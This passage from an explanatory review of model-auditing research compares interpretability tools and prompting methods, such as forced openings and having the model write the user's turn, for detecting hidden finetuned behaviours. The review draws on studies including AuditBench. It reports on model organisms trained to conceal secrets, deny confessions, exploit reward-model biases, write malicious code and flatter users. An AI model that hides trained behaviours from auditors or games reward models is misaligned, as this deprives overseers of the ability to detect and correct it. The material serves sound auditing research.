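A quirk is easier to detect with any method when the model shows it more often, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the variants of each quirk showed it about equally often. The OLMo submarine models in the main comparison mentioned submarines in 75% to 81% of their answers to military prompts. The corresponding rates were 23% to 31% for the cake facts and 9% to 15% for the preference for Italian food. On general prompts, the quirks appeared in only 0.14% of answers on average. A language model that saw only samples of ordinary output could rarely guess the quirk, but it did moderately well on the OLMo submarine models made with synthetic documents, so the researchers excluded those from the main results.

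For the logit lens test, Szablewski and colleagues recorded activations on 10,000 ordinary chats, at the last three tokens of the prompt and the first 32 of the response. At each position, a language model judge that knew the quirk marked which of the top 100 tokens were relevant to it. The score is the total probability of the marked tokens, averaged over the positions. A real auditor wouldn't know which tokens to mark, so the scores overstate how well the method would work in practice. To see how high a score could get by chance, they also had the judge for each quirk mark the tokens of models with a different quirk. They called the resulting threshold the noise floor.

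These scores for the OLMo submarine models, in parts per million, come from applying the lens to the activation difference (first score) and to the finetuned model alone (second score). OLMo has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15.

| Training | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 51 / 807 | 12,000 / 3.0 | 34,000 / 0.9 |
| DPO, mixed | 239 / 509 | 73,000 / 11.5 | 95,000 / 2.8 |
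| DPO, unmixed | 293 / 536 | 101,000 / 10.7 | 208,000 / 3.4 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 475 / 238 | 7,520 / 0.5 | 162,000 / 4.3 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 432 / 241 | 3,340 / 2.5 | 687,000 / 12.0 |

At the last layer, relevant tokens get between 3.4% and 68.7% of the probability in the difference, but at most 0.0012% in the finetuned model alone. The first share is more than 30,000 times the second in every row. One layer earlier, the ratio ranges from about 1,300 to 15,000.

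In the last column, the finetuned-only score is close to the probability that the model will write something related to submarines in an ordinary chat, because the logit lens at the last layer gives the model's own prediction. That probability should be tiny, since the models hardly ever show the quirk outside military discussions. At this layer, an auditor can learn almost nothing from the lens on the finetuned model alone that they couldn't learn from its outputs.

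At layer 7, the finetuned model alone scores higher than the difference for all three DPO models, but none of its scores there is above the noise floor, so this doesn't show that the lens works at that layer without a base model. Szablewski and colleagues didn't remove military subjects from the chats, so a few conversations about war might account for the relevant tokens. The same tokens would then appear for the base model, and subtraction would remove them.

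The cake and Italian food models are less informative. At the last two layers, the scores for the finetuned model alone were all below one in a million. Most were exactly zero, which means the judge found no relevant token in the top 100 at any position. But the difference also scored low, with a maximum of 2.4% for both quirks, and many of the logit lens scores were below the noise floor. An auditor with the base model would have struggled with these quirks too, so most of the evidence about what is lost without the base model comes from the submarine models.

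### Layers and training methods

ADL reads the middle layer, but Szablewski and colleagues mostly got better logit lens results near the end of the network. At layer 7, only the difference for the submarine models gave a signal above the noise floor. Steering worked better at the middle layer for Italian food and at later layers for submarines. An auditor therefore has to try several layers, and each adds lists in which a word may look suspicious by chance.

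The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Szablewski and colleagues also tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When the oracles received activation differences, a second language model identified the quirk from their answers 41.1% of the time for directly trained models and 16.3% for distilled students of those models. The rate was lowest for students of DPO models, at 5.6%. Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score for nearly every quirk with both oracles and steering.

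Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual organisms are easy to read partly because their training text is stylistically unnatural. A student doesn't pick up that style because it learns the quirk from another model's ordinary answers. When they rebuilt the submarine models with generated chats instead of rewritten real ones, the new models were also harder to read, although they mentioned submarines about as often.

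Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with OLMo models, the oracles did substantially worse with mixing in two, substantially better in two, and about the same in four. Minder and colleagues had found that even a small amount of ordinary text weakened the trace. The results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that the mixed models showed the quirk as often as the others. It may also matter that about 36% of one of their sources of unrelated data was duplicates, which they discovered only after the experiments.

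Where scores were above the noise floor, both the oracles and the logit lens did better with the difference from the base model than with the finetuned model alone. On the Italian food models, oracles that read only the finetuned model scored about the same for every training method, while scores with the difference varied widely. A ranking of organisms from easy to hard may therefore not hold for an auditor without the base model.

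These models have about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, and larger models may differ. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order barely changed the scores, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences between methods. The results show that success on one organism, built in one way, is weak evidence of how a method will do on others. Szablewski and colleagues also point out that many frontier models have no natural reference model, and their own results from the finetuned model alone were often poor.

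### Where one model was enough

The lenses have done better when researchers knew which prompts to use. One example is the Taboo models, which play a guessing game and hide a secret word. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built them for *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* and used the logit lens among other tools. Minder and colleagues credit that work with showing that interpretability methods can elicit hidden knowledge from a model.

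These models suit a lens very well. The secret is one word, such as "gold" or "smile", so a list of tokens can contain the entire answer. The auditor can easily start a game, and any turn makes the model use the word in its computation. The model isn't allowed to say the word, so the lens can reveal information that its written output leaves out.

The choice of layer probably matters too. A lens at the last layer shows the words the model is about to write, which are the hints. A tuned lens may have the same problem at earlier layers, since it is trained to match the final output. The secret should be easiest to read at layers late enough for the lens to work but before the model settles on its next word.

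An auditor also has to be careful about when in the game they read the activations. After a model has written that its word is a yellow metal used in jewellery, any competent model that reads the conversation will have "gold" in its activations, so finding the word there shows only that the model can solve the riddle. Finding "gold" before the first hint is much better evidence that the model already had a secret.

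Gurnee and colleagues (2026) applied the J-lens to two misaligned models in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues' summary of the results, one model had learned to exploit biases in a reward model, which scores answers during training, and the J-lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Both sets of activations came from prompts that elicited the behaviour.

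This goes further than finding a secret word, because "secretly" describes how the model is acting, not something it was hiding from a player. But it is weaker evidence if the auditor doesn't already know what is wrong. The researchers knew what they had trained into the models, so they could recognise the words that fitted. An auditor without that knowledge would see the same words among many others, and might also see "trick" when an honest model explains a clever piece of code.

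Szablewski and colleagues ran into this problem with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into features, many of which come with a short description of what they respond to. They gave the Gemma models 20 prompts that were about the trigger subject but avoided the reaction, such as military prompts that didn't mention submarines, and checked for active features related to the reaction. When they looked at which features were more active than in the base model, all five submarine models scored above the noise floor. Without that comparison, a high score wasn't evidence of the finetuning, because the original Gemma model also scored above the floor for submarines and for Italian food. Military prompts apparently activate features related to submarines even in a model that hasn't been trained to like them.

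So a revealing prompt can support the claim "this model does X", but not, by itself, the claim "the finetuning added X".

### What to expect from different kinds of finetuning

The evidence covers only a few kinds of finetuning, so expectations for the rest are partly inference.

**A single-word secret** is the easiest kind for a lens to reveal. An auditor can run many prompts that make the model use the secret, then look for a word that keeps appearing in the lens output but not in the prompts or answers. This is harder if the tokenizer splits the word into several tokens, because the lens then shows only fragments, and a fragment of a drug name or surname may mean nothing to the auditor. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention later work that extends the J-lens to multi-token concepts, which might help.

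**A topic** is much harder to find, even though topics are what ADL finds most easily when it has a base model. The trace of the topic is usually too small to appear in the finetuned activation on ordinary text, and on text about the topic, it appears in every model, including those that weren't finetuned on it. If the auditor already suspects that a model has learned false facts about cake, they will probably learn more by asking it for an oven temperature than by reading its activations, since nothing in that training would teach it to hide the answer.

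A preference can be visible in a finetuned model's outputs and still be hard to attribute to the finetuning. An auditor who finds submarines in three quarters of a model's answers to military prompts has good reason to be suspicious, even without knowing that the original OLMo model mentioned them in 20.7%. The preference for Italian food is much less obvious. The finetuned models showed it in roughly 12% of answers and the original in 3%. An auditor who sees only the 12% might reasonably attribute it to the general popularity of Italian food. A lens doesn't solve this, because the word "pasta" will be in the activations whenever the model is about to recommend it, whether or not finetuning caused the recommendation.

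**A style**, such as flattery or very formal language, is probably the hardest thing to detect with a lens, because styles consist mostly of choices between common words, which appear in the lists anyway. Reading a few dozen answers should reveal a strong style much faster, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether it came from this finetuning or from earlier chat training.

**A conditional behaviour** usually shows in the output when the trigger is in the prompt, and a lens may then add something about how the model represents it. Without the trigger, the activations may contain no sign of the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues made a harder version of each of their backdoors by training the model to stay close to the base model on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the words that would reveal the backdoor far down the lists from ADL and Diff Mining, even though both methods could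 compare the model with its base. If a finetuned model behaves just like its base on every text the auditor tries, reading its activations on those texts will mostly describe the base.

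## Do trained readers of activations work without the base model?

The lenses turn an activation into a list of tokens. Researchers have also trained separate networks that turn activations into labelled features, answers to questions or paragraphs. These readers often beat the lenses, but each one has to learn from a particular model's activations, and in most published tests that model was the base or an ancestor of it. An auditor who has only the finetuned model would have to train the reader on that model's activations, and usually start it from that model's weights too. Very little published work tests readers trained this way.

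### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …,

where almost all of the strengths f are zero on any one input. Training adjusts the directions d, and the rule that computes the strengths, until the sum comes close to h across a large corpus. The directions, called features, have no names at first. Usually a language model looks at the texts on which a feature is strongest and writes a label for it. This gets expensive: Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, spent roughly $1,000 on labels for the first 20,000 features at each of three layers of one small model.

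An SAE trained on one model also runs on its finetunes, because their activations have the same number of entries. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) used an SAE trained on the pretrained version of Gemma 2 9B to read finetunes of the chat version. On the Taboo models, it led to the secret word or a related one in 51% of attempts. On models that had learned to assume the user's gender (male or female), accuracy was 72%. But that required keeping only features whose labels mentioned gender, which an auditor can't do without already suspecting gender. Without this filter, accuracy fell to chance.

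Without the base model, an auditor can still train a new SAE on the finetuned model's activations. This takes a lot of activations (the public Gemma SAEs used about a billion), but the auditor has everything needed to do it. The SAE might include features for baking, French legal writing and refusing a request. Most of its features will have been in the model before finetuning, and the auditor can't tell from the SAE alone which ones are new.

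With both models, there is a way to mark them. Take a feature with direction d and strength f(x) on the text x, and find how much of it best fits each model's activations:

β_model = the number that minimises the sum over texts of ‖h_model(x) − β f(x) d‖²,

ν = β_base / β_finetuned.

If ν is near 0, the feature explains the finetuned model's activations but not the base model's, so it is probably new. If ν is near 1, both models use it. Researchers have used this method to compare a small Gemma model with its chat version, and found features for refusals and for noticing false information from the user. An auditor without the base model can't compute the numerator of ν.

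Guessing from the labels would be a poor substitute. A related method trains one dictionary on both models. It at first seemed to find thousands of features that only the chat model had, but the ratio then showed that most of them were in both models. The ratio also has a weakness, because finetuning can reuse an old feature in a new context. For example, a model that starts mentioning whales after a trigger string may well use the whale feature it already had.

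### Activation oracles

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024, which trains a language model to accept activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. Activation oracles are a more general version, which Karvonen and colleagues trained on a wider mix of tasks. They start from a copy of the chat model whose activations the oracle will read, and repeat three steps:

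1. Run the original chat model on a text and record the activations of some of its tokens at one layer.
2. Write a question in the copy's prompt, with a placeholder for each recorded activation, and add the activations at the placeholders after the second layer.
3. Train a LoRA adapter on the copy so that it gives the right answer.

Their training set had about a million examples. About 600,000 asked for the words just before or after the recorded tokens, 336,000 were yes/no questions about properties such as sentiment or truth, and 64,000 were about the instructions in a system prompt. Training took about ten hours on one GPU for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

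Before adding a recorded vector v, they rescale it to the length of the activation h that is already at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

As with the lenses, the rescaling helps when v is an activation difference but not when it is a whole activation.

Karvonen and colleagues trained every oracle on the original model and then applied it to finetunes without further training, so the base is involved even when nobody subtracts its activations. For the open models, the oracle is the base plus an adapter, so anyone who can run the oracle can also switch off the adapter, run the base, and subtract its activations from the finetune's. Their results without subtraction therefore don't show what an auditor can do without the base.

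### Scores with and without subtraction

Karvonen and colleagues sent the Taboo models a prompt demanding the secret word, which the models declined to give, and passed the activations from the whole prompt to the oracle. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Another test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, against 52% for the best earlier internal method. For the models that assume the user's gender, the oracle identified the assumed gender 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

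Ordinary chat made up 90% of the finetuning data for the Taboo and gender models, so these scores don't depend on the undiluted training that makes many model organisms easy to audit. However, the prompts steered each model directly towards its secret.

The oracle did much worse on facts. Karvonen and colleagues finetuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, with details such as a favourite food, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. Oracles for the open models got about 14% of the details right, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The open models got more than 80% right when asked directly, so the oracle is a bad way to find out what a model knows if the model will answer questions.

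The test with subtraction was different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Karvonen and colleagues gave oracles the activation differences from six models trained on harmful financial, medical or sports advice, and an investigator agent used the oracles' answers to describe the finetuning. The average grade was about 2 out of 5, the same as for ADL. A grade of 2 means that the agent found the topic. A higher grade was hardly possible, because half the training data was ordinary chat and only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside its topic.

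Balasubramanian and Feizi tested each reader on the Taboo models with both the whole activations and the differences. The results were similar, though some readers did slightly better with the differences. The oracle scored 80%, compared with 21% in the earlier test. Balasubramanian and Feizi asked the model for a hint, read the activation just before its answer, counted related words such as "fire" for "flame" as correct, and reported the score from whichever input did better.

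Szablewski and colleagues found that oracles do better with activation differences on their cake, submarine and Italian food models. The results probably disagree because the secret is already a large part of a Taboo model's activations when the model gives a hint, so subtracting the base model's activations adds little.

### An oracle trained on the finetuned model

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether training an oracle on the finetuned model's activations makes it a specialist in that model, and found the opposite.

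They finetuned Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. For each word they made a cooperative version that gives hints and a strict version that refuses to reveal anything, each with and without ordinary chat data mixed in, for a total of 20 models. They then trained a separate oracle on activations from each of these models and another on activations from the original, using the same questions, texts and training procedure. They tested the oracles on activations from five kinds of prompt, ranging from requests for a hint to unrelated questions.

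These are the scores for the cooperative models without mixed-in data, averaged over words and kinds of prompt:

| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| Taboo model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| Taboo model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The strict models were harder for every oracle and the gaps were smaller, but training on a model with the same secret still gave no reliable advantage.

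An oracle trained on the "leaf" model does badly on "leaf" but often still reads other words, so the blind spot is specific to the word. Bersia and Gaintseva also finetuned models with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". Given the same activations, the "leaf" oracle assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

The information does get into the oracle, since a simple classifier could still identify the secret from the oracle's own activations near its last layer, well above chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's adapter from layers 18 to 23 only, the correct word regained more probability than when they removed it anywhere else. Their oracles received the activations at layer 18, so the damage seems to happen soon after the activations enter.

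A plausible explanation is that the secret leaves some trace in nearly every activation the oracle trains on, while none of the training questions are about it. Since the trace doesn't help it answer them, the oracle learns to ignore it. This would have much the same effect as subtracting the finetuned model's own average, which cancels the constant part of what finetuning added. If so, an oracle trained this way would tend to overlook anything the finetuning added everywhere, not just secret words.

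The last row of the table is the closest match to the situation of an auditor without the base model, but it isn't an exact one. All the oracles in the study, including the blind ones, were adapters on the original Qwen3-8B weights, and only the training activations came from the finetunes. An auditor without those weights would have to build the oracle on the finetuned model, which the study doesn't test. That oracle could easily do worse, because it would start as a model that has already learned never to say the word.

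*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) gives some evidence pointing the other way. Qwen's models avoid or misreport some subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Oracles built on them talked about those subjects more freely, even with no activations in the prompt, so oracle training seems to undo some of a model's reluctance. It is not known whether it would do the same for a Taboo model. Testing this would take little compute, and it is probably the most useful missing experiment for this kind of audit.

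Until someone runs this experiment, auditors shouldn't conclude that there is nothing to find if an oracle they trained themselves reports nothing. They could measure what such an oracle misses by finetuning a copy of the audited model on a secret they choose, training a new oracle on that copy, and checking whether the new oracle reports the secret.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs questions with known answers to learn from. A natural language autoencoder does without them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description in English. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Both train together, and the reward is higher the closer the reproduction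 ĥ comes to the original in direction:

reward = −2(1 − cos(h, ĥ)).

These models depend on the audited model's family as much as an oracle does. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model, cut off after the layer in question, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Training was unstable when the verbalizer and reconstructor both began as plain copies, so they are first trained on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. One released verbalizer, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, is a finetune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, according to its model card.

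A verbalizer for the base model may still work on a finetune, depending on how far finetuning moved the activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the share of the variation between activations that remains after translating them into English and back. For 20 Taboo finetunes of Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 0.08 to 0.12 higher than for the original model. It changed little for two Gemma models. For finetunes of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on Taboo prompts. The verbalizer was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by training Qwen2.5 on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

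So a verbalizer made for a public ancestor will probably run on a light finetune, and may fail on a model whose owner trained it much further in private. But a description can allow good reconstruction without mentioning what finetuning added. In the earlier three-token example, the finetuned activation was (100, 8, 5), where the 5 was the "cake" component from finetuning. If a description leads the reconstructor to (100, 8, 0), the cake component is lost, but the cosine with the original is still 0.999, so the reward barely changes.

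In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) read Taboo models without subtraction, using an autoencoder trained on the original Qwen3-8B. Its descriptions mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", activations from earlier layers revealed the secret more reliably than those from layer 24, the only layer the autoencoder was trained on. Longer training kept helping with secret words for most of the run, but it made the autoencoder worse at reporting the steps behind the model's answers to math problems, so an auditor can't assume that more training gives a better audit.

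With the base model available, Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared the readers on differences. The models were three Qwen finetunes trained on harmful advice, and the grades run from 1 to 5:

| Finetuned on | ADL | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Prompting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
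| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The prompting agent could send up to five prompts to both models, and the others couldn't prompt at all. ADL, which needs no training, did best on average. The autoencoder's descriptions typically opened with a remark about genre, such as a blog-style tone, and the agent treated these remarks as the main finding because they appeared every time.

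Blasi Núñez and colleagues also improved the autoencoder by rewarding it for naming the secret words of six training models. On Taboo models it hadn't trained on, the share of its descriptions that contained the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma. An auditor without the base model can't do this training, because the inputs are differences from the base model.

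### Retrieval instead of training

Balasubramanian and Feizi ask whether the training is necessary. Their method, HARP, records about 26 million activations from roughly 3,900 ordinary documents and stores each one with the text around it. To read a new activation, a language model agent looks up the most similar stored ones and identifies what their texts have in common. It can also average the matches into a direction, remove that direction from the activation and search again with what remains.

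Using a single search per activation, HARP found the secret or a related word 73% of the time on the Taboo models, compared with 80% for the oracle and 51% for the SAE. On the gender models, where HARP used differences from the base model, it scored 94%, compared with 91% for the oracle and 72% for the SAE. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that the oracle succeeds on Taboo largely through retrieval, which seems right for secrets that are single common words.

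An auditor without the base model can build such a database by running the finetuned model on a few thousand documents, which makes HARP the easiest of these methods to adapt. But HARP subtracts the database's average activation from every vector before it searches. Balasubramanian and Feizi apparently built their database from the original Gemma model, so the constant part of what finetuning added stays in the search vector. If the database comes from the finetuned model, its average also contains that part, and the subtraction removes it. A secret that the model uses while giving hints should survive, but a faint topic present on all inputs would disappear.

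### Descriptions of things that aren't there

SAE features and retrieved texts can mislead, and a reader that writes sentences can also fabricate claims. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express doubt.

Jakkli and colleagues tested the released Qwen oracles. Of 77 answers about what a model was doing while it solved problems, a judge rated 49.4% as vague or generic. When asked for the result of a sum that the model was about to give, the oracle kept answering "10" and "12", even when the correct result was −8,369. These activations came from the model that the oracle was trained on, so a finetune's are unlikely to be easier to read.

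One of their tests kept the text the same and changed the information the model had. They gave a model either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact missing, and let it reason. They then passed the oracle only the activations on neutral phrases that appeared in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was.

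The oracles may be paraphrasing the text around an activation instead of reading the model's state. They can recover that text because more than half of their training consists of predicting nearby words. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason for about 10% of some 2,300 places where a model changed course in its reasoning, and around half of those reasons could also be worked out from the preceding text alone. Jakkli and colleagues did find real signal elsewhere, when an oracle detected that they were steering a model towards talking like a pirate before the change was visible in the model's writing.

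Natural language autoencoders have a related problem, because they are rewarded for reconstruction and a false description can still allow good reconstruction. If the verbalizer always writes "a letter from a sailor" for recipes, the reconstructor can learn that the phrase means a recipe. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found private codes of this kind in a synthetic setting, where the share of claims that reconstruction depended on exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses another case, in which descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of attempts, but their developer didn't take this as evidence that the descriptions were good.

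Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final phase of training, in which a language model acted as a judge, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can only check claims against the text, so it can't confirm claims about a hidden behaviour, which by definition the text doesn't show.

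An auditor can check what a reader got from an activation by running the reader again with the activation removed or replaced. On the politically sensitive subjects, Jakkli and colleagues ran the oracle without activations and also gave an ordinary copy of Qwen only the conversation. Both did about as well as the oracle with activations, and sometimes better, so the oracle's answers were not evidence that it had read what the model was hiding from its activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues instead checked how often the reader produced each secret word for models with other secrets. Most words appeared mainly for the right model, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared for nearly all of them. An auditor who saw "book" in one model's descriptions and had no other model to compare would have taken it as evidence of that model's secret.

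These controls change when the reader starts from the finetuned weights, as it must if the base model is missing. Such a reader has also learned whatever the finetuning taught. If it answers that cakes bake at 450 degrees, the claim could come from the activation or from the reader's own weights. The same answer with no activation in the prompt would still be a useful lead, since the claim probably came from the audited model. But the auditor is then questioning a modified copy of that model, and should ask the original finetuned model the same question.

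## Do internal methods find more than prompting does?

An auditor can run the finetuned model and read what it writes, without looking at its activations. This takes no extra training and no base model. In the largest published comparison, the best tools used only the model's outputs. Internal methods did better in some narrower tests, mostly when the auditor already knew what kind of secret to look for.

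### Four ways to prompt a model

An auditor can start by asking the model about its goals or biases, or by giving it ordinary tasks and watching for odd behavior. A developer can train a model to deny having a secret, so a denial is weak evidence.

Prefilling gets around some denials. The auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. After an opening like that, the model is unlikely to refuse.

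**Raw text completion** means prompting a chat model without the chat format, the special markers that normally separate the user's messages from the model's own. The model then continues whatever text it gets, as a pretrained model would. The text can be as short as the word "Dear".

To have the model **write the user's turn**, the auditor gives it the chat-format marker that opens a user's message. The model then writes a message that a user might send.

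The last two can reproduce text like the finetuning data because the prompt says so little. In an ordinary chat, a question about photosynthesis gets an answer about photosynthesis, whatever the finetuning was about. When the prompt contains almost nothing, the model has to pick a subject itself, and it tends to pick one that it has learned to expect. Finetuning on a set of documents minimises

loss = −Σ log p(document),

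which makes documents of that kind more probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finetuning raises the share of unprompted texts about baking from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. An auditor who samples 100 completions should then see about five on baking, where the base model would probably have written none.

Having the model write the user's turn may work for another reason too. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), which introduced the method, suggests that a model learns to keep secrets as the assistant, and that the habit may not carry over when it writes as the user.

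### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of prompting with internal methods in *AuditBench*. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Meta's public chat model, into 56 models that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

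Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. To implant a behaviour by transcript distillation, they used 6,000 chats, half of which demonstrate it. To implant it by synthetic document finetuning, they used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

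They then used an automated pipeline to provoke confessions and had a language model rewrite the replies to remove the confessions. They trained half the models to imitate the rewritten replies, using supervised finetuning (SFT). They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the audited model and set that model's system prompt, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if a judge found at least one guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

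The agent had no training data and couldn't chat with the original Llama model, so its position was close to that of an auditor without the base model. But it knew there was something to find, as is usual with model organisms, and it didn't have to say which of its ten guesses was right.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text, user's turn or forced openings, used by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
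| Raw text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the tool runs the audited model on all of them and returns the results. The scaffolding made a large difference. The same three methods did not help the agent when it had to think of the prompts itself. Petri is a separate auditing agent that turns short instructions into long conversations, and its default instructions are mostly about high-stakes sabotage.

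All five internal tools did worse overall than the three scaffolded ones. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models. The activation oracle did better, as did steering with a vector taken from forced openings that elicit confessions. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

Some of these tools were also trained on the base model, which an auditor without access to it couldn't do. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the sparse autoencoders on the public Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is the base here. Published activation oracles are also trained on the original model. The logit lens and the steering vectors needed only the audited model. A missing base model therefore can't explain the autoencoders' poor results, and an auditor who had to train new ones would have little reason to expect better.

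### Results by training method

Success rates differed greatly between the four groups of models. Scaffolded raw text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on chats. This gap would be expected if the method works by replaying the finetuning data. A model trained on reports about PRISM-4's flaws will sometimes write another such report, which names the flaw.

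How much the internal tools helped also depended on the training. On document-trained models with SFT, their average success was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. On chat-trained models with SFT, both averaged about 34%. On models with KTO, the internal tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate, by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for chat-trained ones.

Average success across tools was lowest for the chat-trained models with KTO, at 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group. On the KTO group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Few real finetuning datasets contain thousands of documents describing the model's hidden behaviour, so the results on chat-trained models are probably more representative of an ordinary audit.

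Success also depended on the behaviour. With plain chat, the agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding, since these show up in ordinary answers. Petri's summaries helped with other behaviours. With them, the agent found deference to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its success on the animal welfare behaviour fell from 60 runs to 37.

The most striking result came from having the model write the user's turn. One model is kind only to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely discovered this with plain chat, and no internal tool helped. With the scaffolded user's turn, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the chat-trained version, both with SFT. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different laboratories.

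It isn't obvious why this worked on the chat-trained version. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviour by training only on the assistant's messages, so that stage didn't train the model to predict what users write. Overfitting, which Minder and colleagues suspect causes the traces in activations, may be the explanation. If much of the training data involves Anthropic, the model may learn to bring up Anthropic everywhere, including in the user messages it generates.

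In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues also scanned 11,060 transcripts for odd behaviours that nobody had planted, and found one that they could reproduce. Some models didn't stop at the end of a reply and went on to write the user's next message. The cause was a mistake in the KTO data, where 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message as the target. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, and the success rates above come from the corrected models.

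They could trace that behaviour to the finetuning because they had the training data and the original model, which didn't show it. They also point out that they didn't remove the original Llama's own quirks, so an agent might report a real problem that the finetuning hadn't caused. The benchmark would count that report as a failure, even though it would be useful to an auditor who only wants to know what the model does.

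### Do models know what they have learned?

If a finetuned model could describe its own new behaviours, an auditor could just ask it about them. Betley and colleagues argue in *Tell me about yourself* that language models are aware of behaviours they have learned. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues provide some evidence by measuring how often their models confessed before and after being trained not to. They counted a confession only when the model described its hidden behaviour in reply to a prompt unrelated to that behaviour.

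Before that training, all the document-trained models confessed frequently. Most of the chat-trained models didn't confess reliably, although forced openings got confessions from some of them. SFT lowered the rates and KTO lowered them further.

Sheshadri and colleagues take the confessions as a sign that the models are aware of their behaviours. That seems too generous for the document-trained models. They were trained on thousands of documents in which PRISM-4 has the behaviour, and their system prompt identified them as PRISM-4. Repeating those descriptions requires little more than memory. The chat-trained models are a better test because their training demonstrates the behaviour without describing it, but the evidence of awareness in them is much weaker.

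Self-report is still worth trying, with forced openings as well as plain questions, because it takes almost no effort. But the auditor needs to test any behaviour the model describes, since the model may have had it before finetuning or may not have it at all.

### Why good evidence often didn't help

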